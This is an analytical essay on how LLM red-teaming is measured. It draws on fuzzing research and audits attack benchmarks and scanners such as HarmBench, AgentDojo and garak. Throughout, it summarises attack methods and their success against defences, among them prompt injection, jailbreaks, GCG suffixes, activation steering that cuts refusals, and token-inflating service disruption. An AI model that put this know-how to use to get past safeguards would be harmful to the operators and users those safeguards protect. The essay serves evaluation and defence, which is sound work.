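### Comparing systems

A fixed library tests every system with the same attacks, whereas an adaptive search sends each system different ones, so a difference in scores may come from the system or from how well the search happened to go. Nasr and colleagues broke the PIGuard filter in 71% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while AutoDojo succeeded against it in 4.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and tasks differed, but so did the searches. Nasr and colleagues' search had up to 800 tries at each scenario and access to the filter's confidence scores, while AutoDojo had six rounds and received a count of successes. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable even from one defence to the next.

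Comparisons between attack methods have the same problem. Zymet and colleagues report that their method elicited 93.4% of HarmBench's behaviours from Llama-3-70B, against 67.2% for the best rival. Help Net Security points out that the method had 10,000 training trials beforehand and up to 150 attempts at each behaviour, and that the rivals' figures come from earlier publications.

Fixing the attacker model, starting attacks, feedback and number of tries makes a comparison fairer, but more feedback does not always make a search stronger. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON works. But when Ma and colleagues gave their optimizer the reason each attempt had failed and the PIGuard filter's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimizer focused on getting past the filter and wrote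 injections that the agent was less likely to obey.

Adaptive testing also produces new fixed libraries. Ma and colleagues published the injections their search found, sorted by model and defence. These are easy to rerun, but on a new model they are static attacks, and a low success rate may only mean that they don't transfer. Hofer and colleagues used their gradient-based attack to optimise injections on the small Qwen model, then tried them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded.

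## What software fuzzing shows about coverage and benchmark choice

Adaptive red teaming resembles fuzzing, an older method of software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether any make it crash. Miller and colleagues introduced the method in 1990, and in 2020 the leading security and software engineering conferences published almost 50 papers on it. Many such papers report that a new fuzzer beats the old ones, so researchers have studied how far these results depend on the programs and starting files used in the test. They have also studied whether testers can judge a fuzzer by how much of a program it reaches instead of by the bugs it finds. Red teamers face the first question when they rank attacks and systems with a single library, and the second when they defend a library by the range of attacks in it.

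### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzing run begins with one or more seeds, which are sample input files, such as a short clip for a video player. The fuzzer picks a file, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If something interesting happens, it keeps the changed file and may change it again later. It repeats this process for hours or days. A black-box fuzzer records only whether the program crashed. A grey-box fuzzer, such as the widely used AFL, also records which parts of the code ran and keeps the files that reached new parts.

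Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. When a program's next step depends on a condition, each path it could take is called a branch. The software that prepares a program to run can add a counter to every branch, so testers can measure coverage exactly. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Avahi project, whose tests ran 2,335 of 3,046 lines (76.7%) and 139 of 192 functions (72.4%).

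Coverage matters because a fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code that never runs. But running a faulty line often doesn't trigger the bug. A line that divides one number by another may run a million times and fail only when the second number is zero.

### Whether coverage predicts bugs

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* and found that 14 used coverage to judge how well a fuzzer worked. Klees and colleagues accept coverage only as a secondary measure, after the number of distinct bugs found. They see no fundamental reason why more coverage should mean finding more bugs, since a fuzzer can do well by concentrating on a few error-prone parts of a program. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, gave this view some support, as the correlations between line coverage and distinct bugs were mostly below 0.60.

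*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) reports a much larger test of ten fuzzers on 24 open-source programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each pairing. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software grouped into 409 apparent bugs. Two engineers then removed the remaining duplicates, leaving 235. In the average program, coverage and the number of bugs found had a correlation of 0.91. But the ranking of the ten fuzzers by coverage had a correlation of only 0.50 with their ranking by bugs found.

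Böhme and colleagues got the 0.91 by comparing coverage and bugs at successive moments during the runs. Both totals can only grow during a run, so they would rise together even if they were barely related. They got the 0.50 by comparing different fuzzers at the same moment, which is the comparison someone choosing a fuzzer needs. A red-team suite that runs for longer will likewise try more kinds of attack and find more bypasses, but that doesn't show that a library with more kinds of attack finds more than a narrower library of the same size.

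In July 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues, in *In Bugs We Trust?*, offered a new explanation for the weak agreement between the rankings. Böhme is one of the authors. They suspected that the ranking by bugs was itself unreliable, because bugs are rare and a few lucky finds can move a fuzzer several places. To test this, they borrowed a measure from psychology called split-half reliability. It divides a set of test programs at random into halves B₁ and B₂, ranks the fuzzers separately on each, and averages the correlation r between the two rankings over many such divisions:

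γ = average of r(ranking on B₁, ranking on B₂)

They applied it to the 2022 data, which came from Google's FuzzBench platform, and to new runs on Magma, a benchmark made by putting 138 old bugs back into newer versions of nine programs.

| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

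On FuzzBench, past coverage predicts which fuzzer will find the most bugs in new programs better than past bug counts do. On Magma, a benchmark meant for counting bugs, the two are about equally useful. Results from a single program are of little use for this prediction. On FuzzBench, the ranking of fuzzers by bugs found in one program had a correlation of just 0.07 with the ranking on another.

Unreliable measures can't agree closely, even if they measure the same thing. A standard correction divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For FuzzBench this gives

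0.63 / √(0.84 × 0.37) ≈ 1.13

and for Magma about 0.89. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so these are rough estimates. Still, they suggest that coverage and bugs would put these fuzzers in nearly the same order if the benchmarks were large enough. That would make Klees and colleagues too pessimistic about coverage, at least for fuzzers of this type. Six of the nine on FuzzBench are AFL or versions of it, and the result may not extend to tools that work differently.

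Red teamers could run the same check on results they already have by randomly splitting the attacks in each family into halves, ranking the families by success rate on each half, and comparing the rankings. The check needs several attacks per family, which the MLCommons benchmark lacked in at least three of its categories. Close agreement between the halves would show only that the ranking is stable for libraries of the same makeup. If a library has no indirect injections, neither half will have any, and the rankings may match perfectly despite the omission.

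### Evidence from a million sessions

Shirai and colleagues studied coverage in ordinary use rather than in a benchmark. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes more than a thousand open-source projects, usually once a day. Using data from about 1.12 million sessions on 878 projects, the researchers compared sessions that found no bugs with those where they could match a bug to coverage data for the same version of the code.

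| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Unchanged | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

These shares imply that the odds of finding a bug were about 7.5 times as high when coverage rose, and about 4.5 times as high when it fell, as when it stayed the same. Reaching less of a program can't by itself expose more bugs, and Shirai and colleagues attribute the falls to large changes in the code. Newly written code often contains new bugs and also changes the coverage figure, so it could account for much of both patterns. The study therefore shows that changes in coverage and bugs tend to occur together, but it doesn't show that raising coverage finds bugs.

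A coverage percentage can fall because there is more to cover. In the same data, the cryptography library mbedtls grew while its tests kept running about the same number of lines, so its coverage fell almost without interruption over 2,247 reports. An attack library's coverage of a list of attack types would fall in the same way if someone lengthened the list.

### Reaching a fault and detecting it

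In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) planted 141,278 small faults in seven programs, for instance by replacing a "less than" with a "greater than or equal to", and counted how many each fuzzer reached and how many it detected. The best fuzzer, AFL++, reached 30.9% of the faults but detected only 8.8%, so it missed more than two thirds of those it reached.

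Some of the planted changes did not affect the program's behaviour, so no tester could have caught them. Most of the undetected faults that Görz and colleagues examined by hand did affect it, but without causing a crash. Adding a tool that reports hidden memory errors raised the share of reached faults that were detected from 28.3% to 34.2%.

Including an attack that could exploit a weakness in an attack library corresponds to reaching a fault in fuzzing. The attack may still fail because of its wording, or succeed without the judge detecting it. A library that contains every known attack family can therefore miss weaknesses to many of them.

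### How starting files change the result

Klees and colleagues compared the fuzzer AFL with a modified version called AFLFast, running each at least 30 times per set-up for 24 hours each time. On nm, a tool that lists the names used inside a compiled program, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes to AFL's 448 when both started from an empty file. When both started from a small valid program, the medians were 24 and 23, so changing only the starting file removed nearly all of AFLFast's apparent advantage.

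The choice of seed, the input file a fuzzer starts from, changed which method found more crashes in the video program FFmpeg. Starting from an empty file, the fuzzer AFL found a median of about 380 crashes, and a version of AFL with coverage tracking turned off found none. With a short generated video as the seed, the version without tracking found 5,000 and ordinary AFL found 102. Klees and colleagues counted crashes rather than distinct bugs, and they note that the differences might shrink if many of the crashes had the same cause. Most of the 32 papers they reviewed treated the choice of seed casually, so readers could not tell how much it had affected the results.

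The origin of the seeds can matter as much as their contents. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) ran four fuzzers on lcms, a library that handles colours in images: AFL, AFL++ (an extended version of AFL), LibFuzzer, and Entropic (which is based on LibFuzzer). Each fuzzer started first from seed files that LibFuzzer had generated in earlier runs, then from seed files that AFL had generated.

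| Rank by coverage | Seeds made by LibFuzzer | Seeds made by AFL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AFL++ | Entropic |
| 2 | Entropic | LibFuzzer |
| 3 | AFL | AFL++ |
| 4 | LibFuzzer | AFL |

A randomly chosen AFL run had an 85% chance of beating a randomly chosen LibFuzzer run with LibFuzzer's files, but less than a 1% chance with AFL's files. This is probably because a fuzzer's own output already contains most of what it finds easily, which leaves it little to add. Someone who had used only one of the two sets would have reported a clear and statistically significant winner.

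Many red-team searches, including AutoDojo, also start from stored material. If an earlier version of one search produced the starting attacks, that search could be at a disadvantage against a rival in the same way. Testers can check for this by repeating the comparison with starting attacks from another source.

### Measuring the effect of the benchmark

A reversal on one program might not generalize, so Wolff and colleagues also measured how strongly a benchmark's properties affect fuzzer rankings across 11 programs from FuzzBench. They ran each of the same four fuzzers on each program 24 times, for 24 hours per trial, or 1,056 runs in all. Benchmarks normally give every trial the same starting files, but here each trial on a program began with a different random sample from a large stock of files that OSS-Fuzz had collected over years. All four fuzzers got the same sample in a given trial.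 The samples varied widely in size, so some trials began with most of the reachable code already covered and others with much less.

For each trial, Wolff and colleagues recorded the number of seeds, their average size and running time, and how much of the program they covered at the start. They also recorded the program's size and two details of its code, then ranked the four fuzzers by the number of branches each had reached after a day.

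Their first analysis considered each property separately. LibFuzzer's rank worsened as programs got larger and as the starting files got larger, slower or more comprehensive. When programs were ordered from smallest to largest, moving ten places toward the largest improved AFL++'s rank by about one place out of four and worsened LibFuzzer's by about one. No property had a statistically significant effect on Entropic's rank.

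They then combined the properties in a multiple linear regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome while holding the others fixed:

R = α + Σ β_p X_p + Σ γ_f Y_f + Σ Σ ω_{p,f} X_p Y_f

R is a fuzzer's rank, where 1 is the best. X_p is the trial's position on property p, such as program size. Y_f is 1 if the trial used fuzzer f and 0 otherwise. LibFuzzer is the reference, so α is its rank under baseline conditions. β_p is the effect of property p on LibFuzzer's rank, and γ_f is the difference in rank between fuzzer f and LibFuzzer under baseline conditions. The ω terms matter most for benchmark choice because they measure how much more or less a property affects fuzzer f than it affects LibFuzzer. If every ω were zero, changing the benchmark would not change the gap between any two fuzzers.

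For AFL++ and program size, γ is −1.1 and ω is −0.22. If X counts places above or below the median program, the gap between AFL++ and LibFuzzer is

−1.1 − 0.22X

ranks, where a negative number favours AFL++. On the median program, AFL++ is 1.1 ranks ahead. On the largest of the 11 programs, five places up, it is 2.2 ranks ahead, and on the smallest the gap disappears. A benchmark of small programs would therefore make the two look equal, while one of large programs would put AFL++ far in front. Both results would be correct for programs of that size.

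The evidence about program size is limited because the 1,056 runs covered only 11 programs. Anything else the larger programs had in common could explain the apparent effect of size. The effects of the starting files were smaller on average and differed from program to program. More initial coverage helped AFL++ against Entropic on one image library and hurt it on a tool for capturing network traffic. When Wolff and colleagues let the effects vary by program, their model explained 81% of the variation in rank. The study also ranks fuzzers only by coverage, so it doesn't show whether a ranking by bugs found would shift in the same way.

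The method would suit red teaming well. R could be the rank of an AI system, X the share of role-play attacks in the library, and Y the system under test. Each ω would then show whether adding role-play attacks favours one system over another. With a static library, the tester wouldn't have to run new attacks, because the stored results contain the outcome of each attack on each system. The tester could draw thousands of smaller libraries from these results, each with a different makeup, and rank the systems on every one. To find out the effect of adding a new attack family, though, the tester would have to write and run attacks of that family.

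### A benchmark that rewarded one trick

LAVA-M is a set of programs in which researchers planted artificial bugs, all of one kind. Each bug depends on a 32-bit "magic" value in the input. Random changes to a file have about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing that value. But the program has to compare the input with the value, so a fuzzer that extracts it from the program and copies it into the file triggers the bug immediately.

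In 2018, two researchers published a fuzzer called Angora that did extremely well on LAVA-M. Its main innovation was to search by gradient descent, adjusting the input in small steps that bring it closer to meeting a condition. It also extracted magic values, which was not a new technique. Wolff and colleagues quote a 2019 analysis by Zeller and two co-authors, which found that the extraction accounted for Angora's success and that gradient descent contributed little. The LAVA-M results were therefore weak evidence for Angora's main innovation. Böhme and colleagues call this a particularly severe case and say that it invalidates some of the evidence in a widely cited paper.

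AgentDojo's single static template similarly made the PIGuard filter look perfect. In both cases, a more varied test would have exposed the problem. Böhme and colleagues also recommend testing a new fuzzing technique by adding it to an existing fuzzer and comparing the two versions, so that nothing else differs. Testing Angora with and without gradient descent would have shown how little that technique added.

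A benchmark can also gradually become less useful as developers tune their tools to it. Over two years, people ran more than 100 FuzzBench experiments on AFL++, and some researchers worried that AFL++ was improving on FuzzBench more than at fuzzing in general. Böhme and colleagues advise developers to build a fuzzer using one set of programs and run the final test on another.

Benchmarks built from known bugs are also biased by how those bugs were found. A fuzzer that helped find them may look better than it is, while one that is good at finding new kinds of bugs may look worse. Görz and colleagues describe the opposite effect for bugs taken from released software. If developers used AFL before a release, they will have fixed the bugs that AFL finds easily, and AFL will do poorly on the rest. Scores therefore depend on how the bugs were found and which ones were already fixed, so the number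 of bugs in a benchmark isn't enough to interpret them.

### Estimating what testing has not yet found

When a long fuzzing run stops finding anything new, the tester wants to know whether much is left to find. Marcel Böhme's STADS framework addresses this question with methods from ecology. A biologist who traps insects in a forest won't catch every species, but can learn something about the missing ones from the species caught exactly once. If there are many of these, the next trap will probably contain a new species. The "species" can be bugs or branches in fuzzing, and could be kinds of failure in red teaming.

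If n tests have turned up f₁ kinds exactly once, the chance that the next test finds a new kind is about

f₁ / n

To see why, let pᵢ be the chance that any one test shows kind i. The chance that n tests all miss this kind and the next one finds it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Summing over all kinds gives the chance that the next test finds a new kind. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing it by n gives the same sum except that the exponent is n − 1 instead of n.

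Suppose 1,000 attacks on a system reveal 20 kinds of failure exactly once each. The chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is about 20/1,000, or 2%. This chance tends to fall as discoveries accumulate, so another 1,000 attacks should reveal no more than about 20 new kinds on average. A team could use this estimate to decide whether a longer run is worth the money.

The share of kinds still missing is a different quantity from the 2% and could be much larger. If there were about 220 rare kinds, each with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in any given attack, a run of 1,000 attacks would typically show 20 of them once and miss about 200.

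The estimate also assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. If a library contains no indirect injections, then pᵢ is zero for every failure that only an indirect injection can cause, and such failures add nothing to either sum. The estimate could fall to zero after a million attacks from the library, even if the first indirect injection would have a 40% chance of success. A low estimate is therefore a reason to stop running the kinds of attacks already in the library, but not a reason to think that the system is safe from other kinds.

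The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a kind. In the earlier worked example, the role-play-heavy library produced 115 bypasses in 1,000 attacks. If the tester counts every differently worded bypass as its own kind, f₁ is 115 and the estimate is 11.5%. If the tester counts only the three families, none appears exactly once, so the estimate for the same run is zero.

An adaptive search also breaks the assumption, because the chances of finding each bug change as the search learns. Shirai and colleagues cite work by Böhme and others showing that existing methods badly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs in grey-box fuzzing. Each interesting file that the fuzzer keeps can make rare bugs easier to find, so a calculation based on earlier tests is out of date. A red-team search that builds on its own successes would probably cause the same error.

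### Where the comparison with language models fails

A program has a definite number of branches, and two testers with the same tools will agree on how many a test has reached. But nobody can list everything a person might write to a language model. Ordinary code coverage doesn't help, because the model runs largely the same calculations on every prompt and coverage would be close to its limit after a handful. Red teamers instead measure coverage against categories that people have drawn up and can change.

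Such categories also lack the logical link that makes code coverage useful. If a line never runs, no test can have exposed a bug in it. But an attack in one category may expose a weakness that attacks in another category also exploit, so a library that omits a category may still reveal the weaknesses that category would have found. The finding that code coverage predicts bugs fairly well is therefore no evidence that covering more attack categories will reveal more weaknesses. Someone would have to test that directly, for example by comparing broad and narrow libraries of equal size on the same systems.

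Crashes are easier to recognise than bypasses of a model's safeguards. A program has either crashed or not, and the file that crashed it will usually crash it again. With a bypass, a judge has to decide whether the answer is harmful and may be wrong, and the model may refuse the same prompt the next time. The comparison with fuzzing works better for tests like AgentDojo, where program code decides whether an attack succeeded.

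Even crash counts can mislead. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a tool that translates names in compiled programs. AFL had classed all of these inputs as "unique". The researchers ran each one on 812 later versions of the tool and noted which repair stopped the crash. Nearly all the crashes came from nine bugs. Three of those bugs accounted for about 98% of the inputs, while another accounted for only two inputs. AFLFast had found many more "unique" crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference could have been due to chance.

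A collection of bypasses may be just as repetitive, but red teamers have no equally good way to find out. If a programmer fixes one fault in cxxfilt and several inputs stop crashing it, those inputs probably had that fault in common. But retraining a language model can change its behaviour across many families of attack at once, so bypasses that stop working together need not have had the same cause.

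## How much of the known attack surface public libraries cover

Red teamers need a map of existing attacks to measure how much a library covers. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built one from 932 research papers and published it in May 2026 with an audit of six public benchmarks. They concluded that the benchmarks cover at most a quarter of the map, but counting the same data another way gives about 80%. The map comes from a single company's database, so it may be skewed in much the same way as the libraries it is used to measure.

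### Building the map

The papers date from 2023 to April 2026. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list the attacks each paper described, excluding attacks on a model's training. Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers and none in the other 69. The researchers then merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 attack groups.

They then sorted the groups into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, which are its narrowest types of attack. The researchers designed the taxonomy, and Gemini did most of the sorting. The papers in the collection describe no attack for 106 of the leaves, such as the one for instructions hidden in a meeting invitation. The researchers added these leaves from the wider security literature or by working out what an attacker could do.

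Each leaf also has a place in a matrix of four targets and six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, a standard list of security threats. An attacker may want to make a system produce harmful text (safety bypass), make it take a harmful action (system hijacking), extract private data (information exfiltration), or waste the system's resources or make it work badly (service disruption).

Iyer and colleagues classify each technique by the defence it bypasses. Instructional attacks override the rules a model should put first, persuasion works against its alignment training, and obfuscation gets past input filters. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to avoid safeguards built for text. Indirect injection exploits a model's trust in outside data, and attacks on model internals exploit its architecture or internal representations. GCG, the automated search for strings that weaken refusals,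 counts as obfuscation because its output gets past filters, regardless of how the search works.

The researchers mapped each benchmark by reading its documentation, matching each attack method to a leaf and looking up the leaf's cell. They counted a cell as fully covered if it had at least five methods or a dedicated test suite, and as partially covered if it had one to four. The attacks in InjecAgent and AgentDojo don't match individual leaves, so the researchers placed them by mechanism and goal.

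The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. H marks full coverage by HarmBench, h marks partial coverage by HarmBench, and A marks full coverage by both InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 h | 108 H | 125 H | 53 h | 0 | 13 |
| System hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 A | 0 |
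| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 A | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Three of the six benchmarks together cover six of the 24 cells, two only partially. The other three, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells because all their attacks are safety bypasses by obfuscation or persuasion. None of the six covers any cell in the service disruption row or the model internals column.

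### What the benchmarks miss

Published attacks show that service disruption is a practical problem. Iyer and colleagues cite one that made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens (the word fragments customers pay for) while their answers stayed correct. Another reduced a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute.

A judge that reads only the answers would record the first attack as a failure. Adding such attacks to an existing library therefore wouldn't be enough. The suite would also have to measure tokens, delay and cost. Iyer and colleagues distinguish gaps like this one from gaps that a benchmark could fill just by adding attacks. They sketch a test for the cell that covers service disruption by instructional attacks, which contains 13 leaves and 37 attack groups from 25 papers.

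The gap in model internals matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. In one cited study, researchers altered the internal activations of Vicuna-7B while it ran, and its refusal rate fell from 82% to 2%. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attempt this, but an outside user of a hosted model can't. Iyer and colleagues say that testing this column requires access to a model's internals. But by their count, only six leaves in the entire taxonomy need access to internals or hardware, so at least 27 of the column's 33 leaves need neither. Another attack in the column adds short pieces of text to queries to make a routing system send them to a more expensive model. Benchmarks could probably cover more of this column than the audit suggests.

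### Cells or leaves

By cells, coverage is 6/24, or 25%. By leaves, it is the number of leaves in the covered cells divided by the number in the taxonomy:

(78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0) / 507 = 409/507 ≈ 81%

The two figures differ so much because the benchmarks cover the cells that researchers have studied most. Safety bypass alone has 377 of the 507 leaves.

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells rather than leaves. They argue that service disruption has few leaves because few people have studied it, not because it is less dangerous. Counting leaves would therefore reward benchmarks for covering the attacks researchers already study most. Another hundred jailbreaks in a benchmark would not help a company worried about attacks that run up its bills.

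This is a good objection to counting leaves, but counting cells has a similar weakness. It gives service disruption by obfuscation, which has one leaf, the same weight as safety bypass by obfuscation, which has 125. Nothing in the data shows that the two are equally dangerous or common.

The coverage figure also depends on how Iyer and colleagues divided the matrix. They divide service disruption into three kinds: exhausting computing power, degrading the system's work and running up costs. If each kind had its own row, the matrix would have 36 cells and coverage would fall to 17%. Counting by row and column instead of by cell gives higher coverage, with benchmarks in three of the four targets and five of the six techniques. The researchers accept that a different grid would change the percentage, but point out that no regrouping of techniques would put a benchmark in the service disruption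 row.

Counting by cells and counting by leaves also both treat a cell as fully covered when a benchmark has barely sampled it. HarmBench has five persuasion methods for a cell with 108 leaves and two cross-modal methods for a cell with 53. Leaving out these two cells lowers coverage to 17% by cells and 55% by leaves.

A stricter count would include only the leaves that match a method. The audit's mapping lists 20 HarmBench methods (the audit's text lists 18), which would cover at most 4% of the taxonomy if each matched only one leaf. The two agent benchmarks would probably add little, since AgentDojo uses only five phrasings of its injections. The actual share is probably higher than 4%, because a single method, such as HarmBench's set of human-written jailbreaks, can include several types of attack.

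Measured coverage changes again with a different taxonomy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort 34 jailbreak methods into seven types, mostly by how the attacker produces the prompt. More than two thirds of the methods use a model's internal scores, have another language model write the attack, or follow a human-designed strategy. HarmBench includes methods of all three types, so it covers at least three of the seven (43%), compared with four of the 24 cells in the matrix (17%). Because their taxonomy includes only jailbreaks, it can't show that HarmBench lacks service disruption attacks. The MLCommons taxonomy is limited to single messages typed by the user, so it wouldn't show every gap either.

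The list of empty cells is more useful to a developer than these percentages, none of which measures how much of the real danger a library covers. The list shows which weaknesses a test could not have found. For example, someone who tests an agent only with HarmBench can't tell whether it is weaker against jailbreaks or against planted instructions.

### Errors in the audit

The audit's claim that its three main benchmarks have no cells in common contradicts its own table, which puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. Only HarmBench shares no cell with the others. The paper's conclusion also describes the three benchmarks as converging on the same narrow slice of the attack surface with zero overlap, which is impossible.

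The mistake matters because researchers can check overlapping benchmarks against each other. If a model does well on InjecAgent and badly on AgentDojo, the difference must come from something other than which cells they cover. The six benchmarks overlap considerably. Four test safety bypass by obfuscation and three test safety bypass by persuasion, while 18 cells have no benchmark.

One of the six covered cells, information exfiltration by indirect injection, has no leaves. Iyer and colleagues describe such attacks as possible but absent from the literature they collected, but InjecAgent, from 2024, has 544 of them, made from 32 data-stealing instructions and 17 user tasks. The most likely explanation is that Iyer and colleagues filed these attacks under system hijacking when they built the taxonomy, since an agent usually has to take an action to send data out, and under information exfiltration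 when they mapped the benchmarks. Filing them under system hijacking both times would reduce the covered cells to five, or 21%.

The boundaries between cells are hard to draw. Two experts independently classified the same 115 attacks and agreed on the cell for 86% of them, but they agreed on only nine of the 15 information disclosure attacks. Counts in small cells are therefore less reliable than counts in large ones.

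These errors don't affect the finding about service disruption and barely change the headline figure, but they show that two people using the same matrix could measure different coverage for the same library.

### The makeup of the map

All 932 papers come from the LLM Security Database kept by Promptfoo, which makes an open-source scanner of the same name. Promptfoo has not published its rules for including papers. To test how representative the database is, Iyer and colleagues checked it against the references of an independent survey. The database contained eight of the 26 referenced papers that fell within its scope. Because the sample is small, the true share of in-scope papers it contains could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%.

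The survey covered attacks on AI agents, so the result suggests that the database has too few papers on that subject in particular. Such a shortage could explain why the taxonomy has 68 leaves for system hijacking and 377 for safety bypass, even if researchers have written a great deal about attacks on agents.

Iyer and colleagues reply that a bias toward popular subjects would strengthen their case, because neglected areas would be even more neglected than they report. This is only half right. If the database has too many jailbreak papers, the full literature must contain more attacks of other kinds than the taxonomy lists. The benchmarks would then miss more than the audit shows, but researchers would have neglected those other attacks less than it suggests.

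Their second reply is stronger. Every technique in the 18 missing papers was already in the taxonomy, because other papers in the database cite it. So the database can miss papers without missing types of attack. But with only 18 papers checked, up to about 15% of such papers could still contain a new technique, and the check doesn't test whether the proportions are right.

Gemini may also have added a bias. An expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks, of which Gemini had listed 76. The nine it missed were all little known, and some were described in the same paragraph and at the same length as famous attacks it listed. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the model more readily recognises attacks it saw often in training. If so, a map made this way will over-represent famous attacks even when the collection of papers does not.

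The results of this kind of audit always depend partly on the makeup of its sources, but some depend on it less than others. The service disruption row would be empty whichever papers the database held, because the four targets come from STRIDE and people read the benchmarks' documentation by hand. The leaf counts, and therefore the 81%, depend heavily on the database. The six techniques depend on it partly, since the researchers derived them from clusters in the taxonomy. If both the papers and the researchers overlooked a technique, the audit has no column for it and can't show that a benchmark omits it.

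The best check would be for a second team to map the known types of attack from different sources, without seeing the first map. The number of types that appear on only one map would give some idea of how many are missing from both.

### Duplicate names and a changing literature

The audit also found that researchers often use different names for the same attack. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated method, under 11 names in 259. A tester who collects attacks by name could add GCG to a library 29 times, giving it 29 times the weight of an attack with a single name. To merge the duplicates, Iyer and colleagues had to compile more than 50 groups of variant names by hand, along with rules to keep specific attacks from being merged into a general term such as "gradient-based".

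A single leaf can also include many different attacks. Sixty of the leaves each contain at least ten techniques. The largest, which covers small changes to images, contains 126, while the average among non-empty leaves is about six. A library with one attack from that largest leaf would get the same credit for covering it as a library with a hundred.

The attacks researchers study have also changed. In the second half of 2023, 92% of the attack groups in the literature aimed at safety bypass. By early 2026 that share had fallen to 74%, while system hijacking had risen from 5% to 16%. The 2023 figures come from only 42 papers, so they are less certain than the later ones. AdvBench, from 2023, and HarmBench, from early 2024, contain only safety bypass attacks. That matched the literature when they appeared, but about a quarter of the attack groups in recent papers have other targets.

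Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the coverage gap may be growing, because no benchmark covers the emerging categories. Their own matrix contradicts this for system hijacking, where InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the cell that contains 45 of the row's 68 leaves.

### What scanners contain

The audit left out public scanners such as garak and Promptfoo. In the most detailed comparison of their contents, from late 2024, Brokman and colleagues sorted the prompts of four scanners into broad families and ran them against four models. All the tools have changed since. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Meta's CyberSecEval mainly tests code written by models.

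| Scanner | Attack family | Prompts | Share of scanner's prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 72% | 21% |
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 20% | 39% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 6% | 46% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 1% | 36% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 75% | 14% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 25% | 45% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 94% | 7% |
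| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 6% | 9% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 53% | 20% |
| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 47% | 10% |

Context and continuation attacks, which are mostly meant to bring out a model's biases, have the lowest success rate of any attack family in garak. They still account for about 57% of garak's bypasses on Llama 3 8B because there are so many of them. On two of the other three models, they also produce more bypasses than any other family despite having the lowest success rate. A developer who ranked repairs by number of bypasses would therefore start with the attacks that are least likely to succeed.

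Ranking by success rate removes this problem, but the ranking then depends on the scanner. In garak's results, all four models are weaker on code generation than on jailbreaks, though one of them by only about a point. In CyberSecEval's results, all four are much stronger on code generation than on jailbreaks. Two teams testing the same model with different scanners could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what to fix first.

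Much of this disagreement comes from what each scanner includes in the family. Garak's code prompts mostly ask for malicious software, while many of CyberSecEval's test whether a model writes insecure code when it completes an ordinary program. Each scanner also uses its own judge, and Brokman and colleagues put the margin of error for code generation at between 15 and 20 percentage points. An error of that size is more than enough to reverse garak's ranking of code generation and jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B, but probably not CyberSecEval's. Similar labels in two reports are weak evidence that the scanners tested the same weakness.

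Newer lists count probes or plugins instead of prompts. NVIDIA's *View Probes and Other Plugins*, which documents the version of garak in the company's auditing software, lists 87 probes in 24 modules. The encoding module has the most, with 15, followed by the module for instructions hidden in documents, with nine. Nine modules have only one probe each, including those for GCG suffixes and for attacks found by tree search. These counts aren't comparable with the 2024 figures, because one probe may send a handful of prompts and another may send hundreds. They may also be out of date, as the page for garak 0.18.0 advertises more than 190 probes.

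A module's size doesn't reflect its importance to garak's developers. Their guide to garak's tiers ranks probes higher if a failure points to a security risk, if the conditions for exploiting it are common, or if the probe tests resistance to adversarial prompts. Encoding probes generally fall into the third tier, which garak's overall score ignores. A user who counts failed probes may therefore see encoding as a major weakness, even though it barely affects the overall score.

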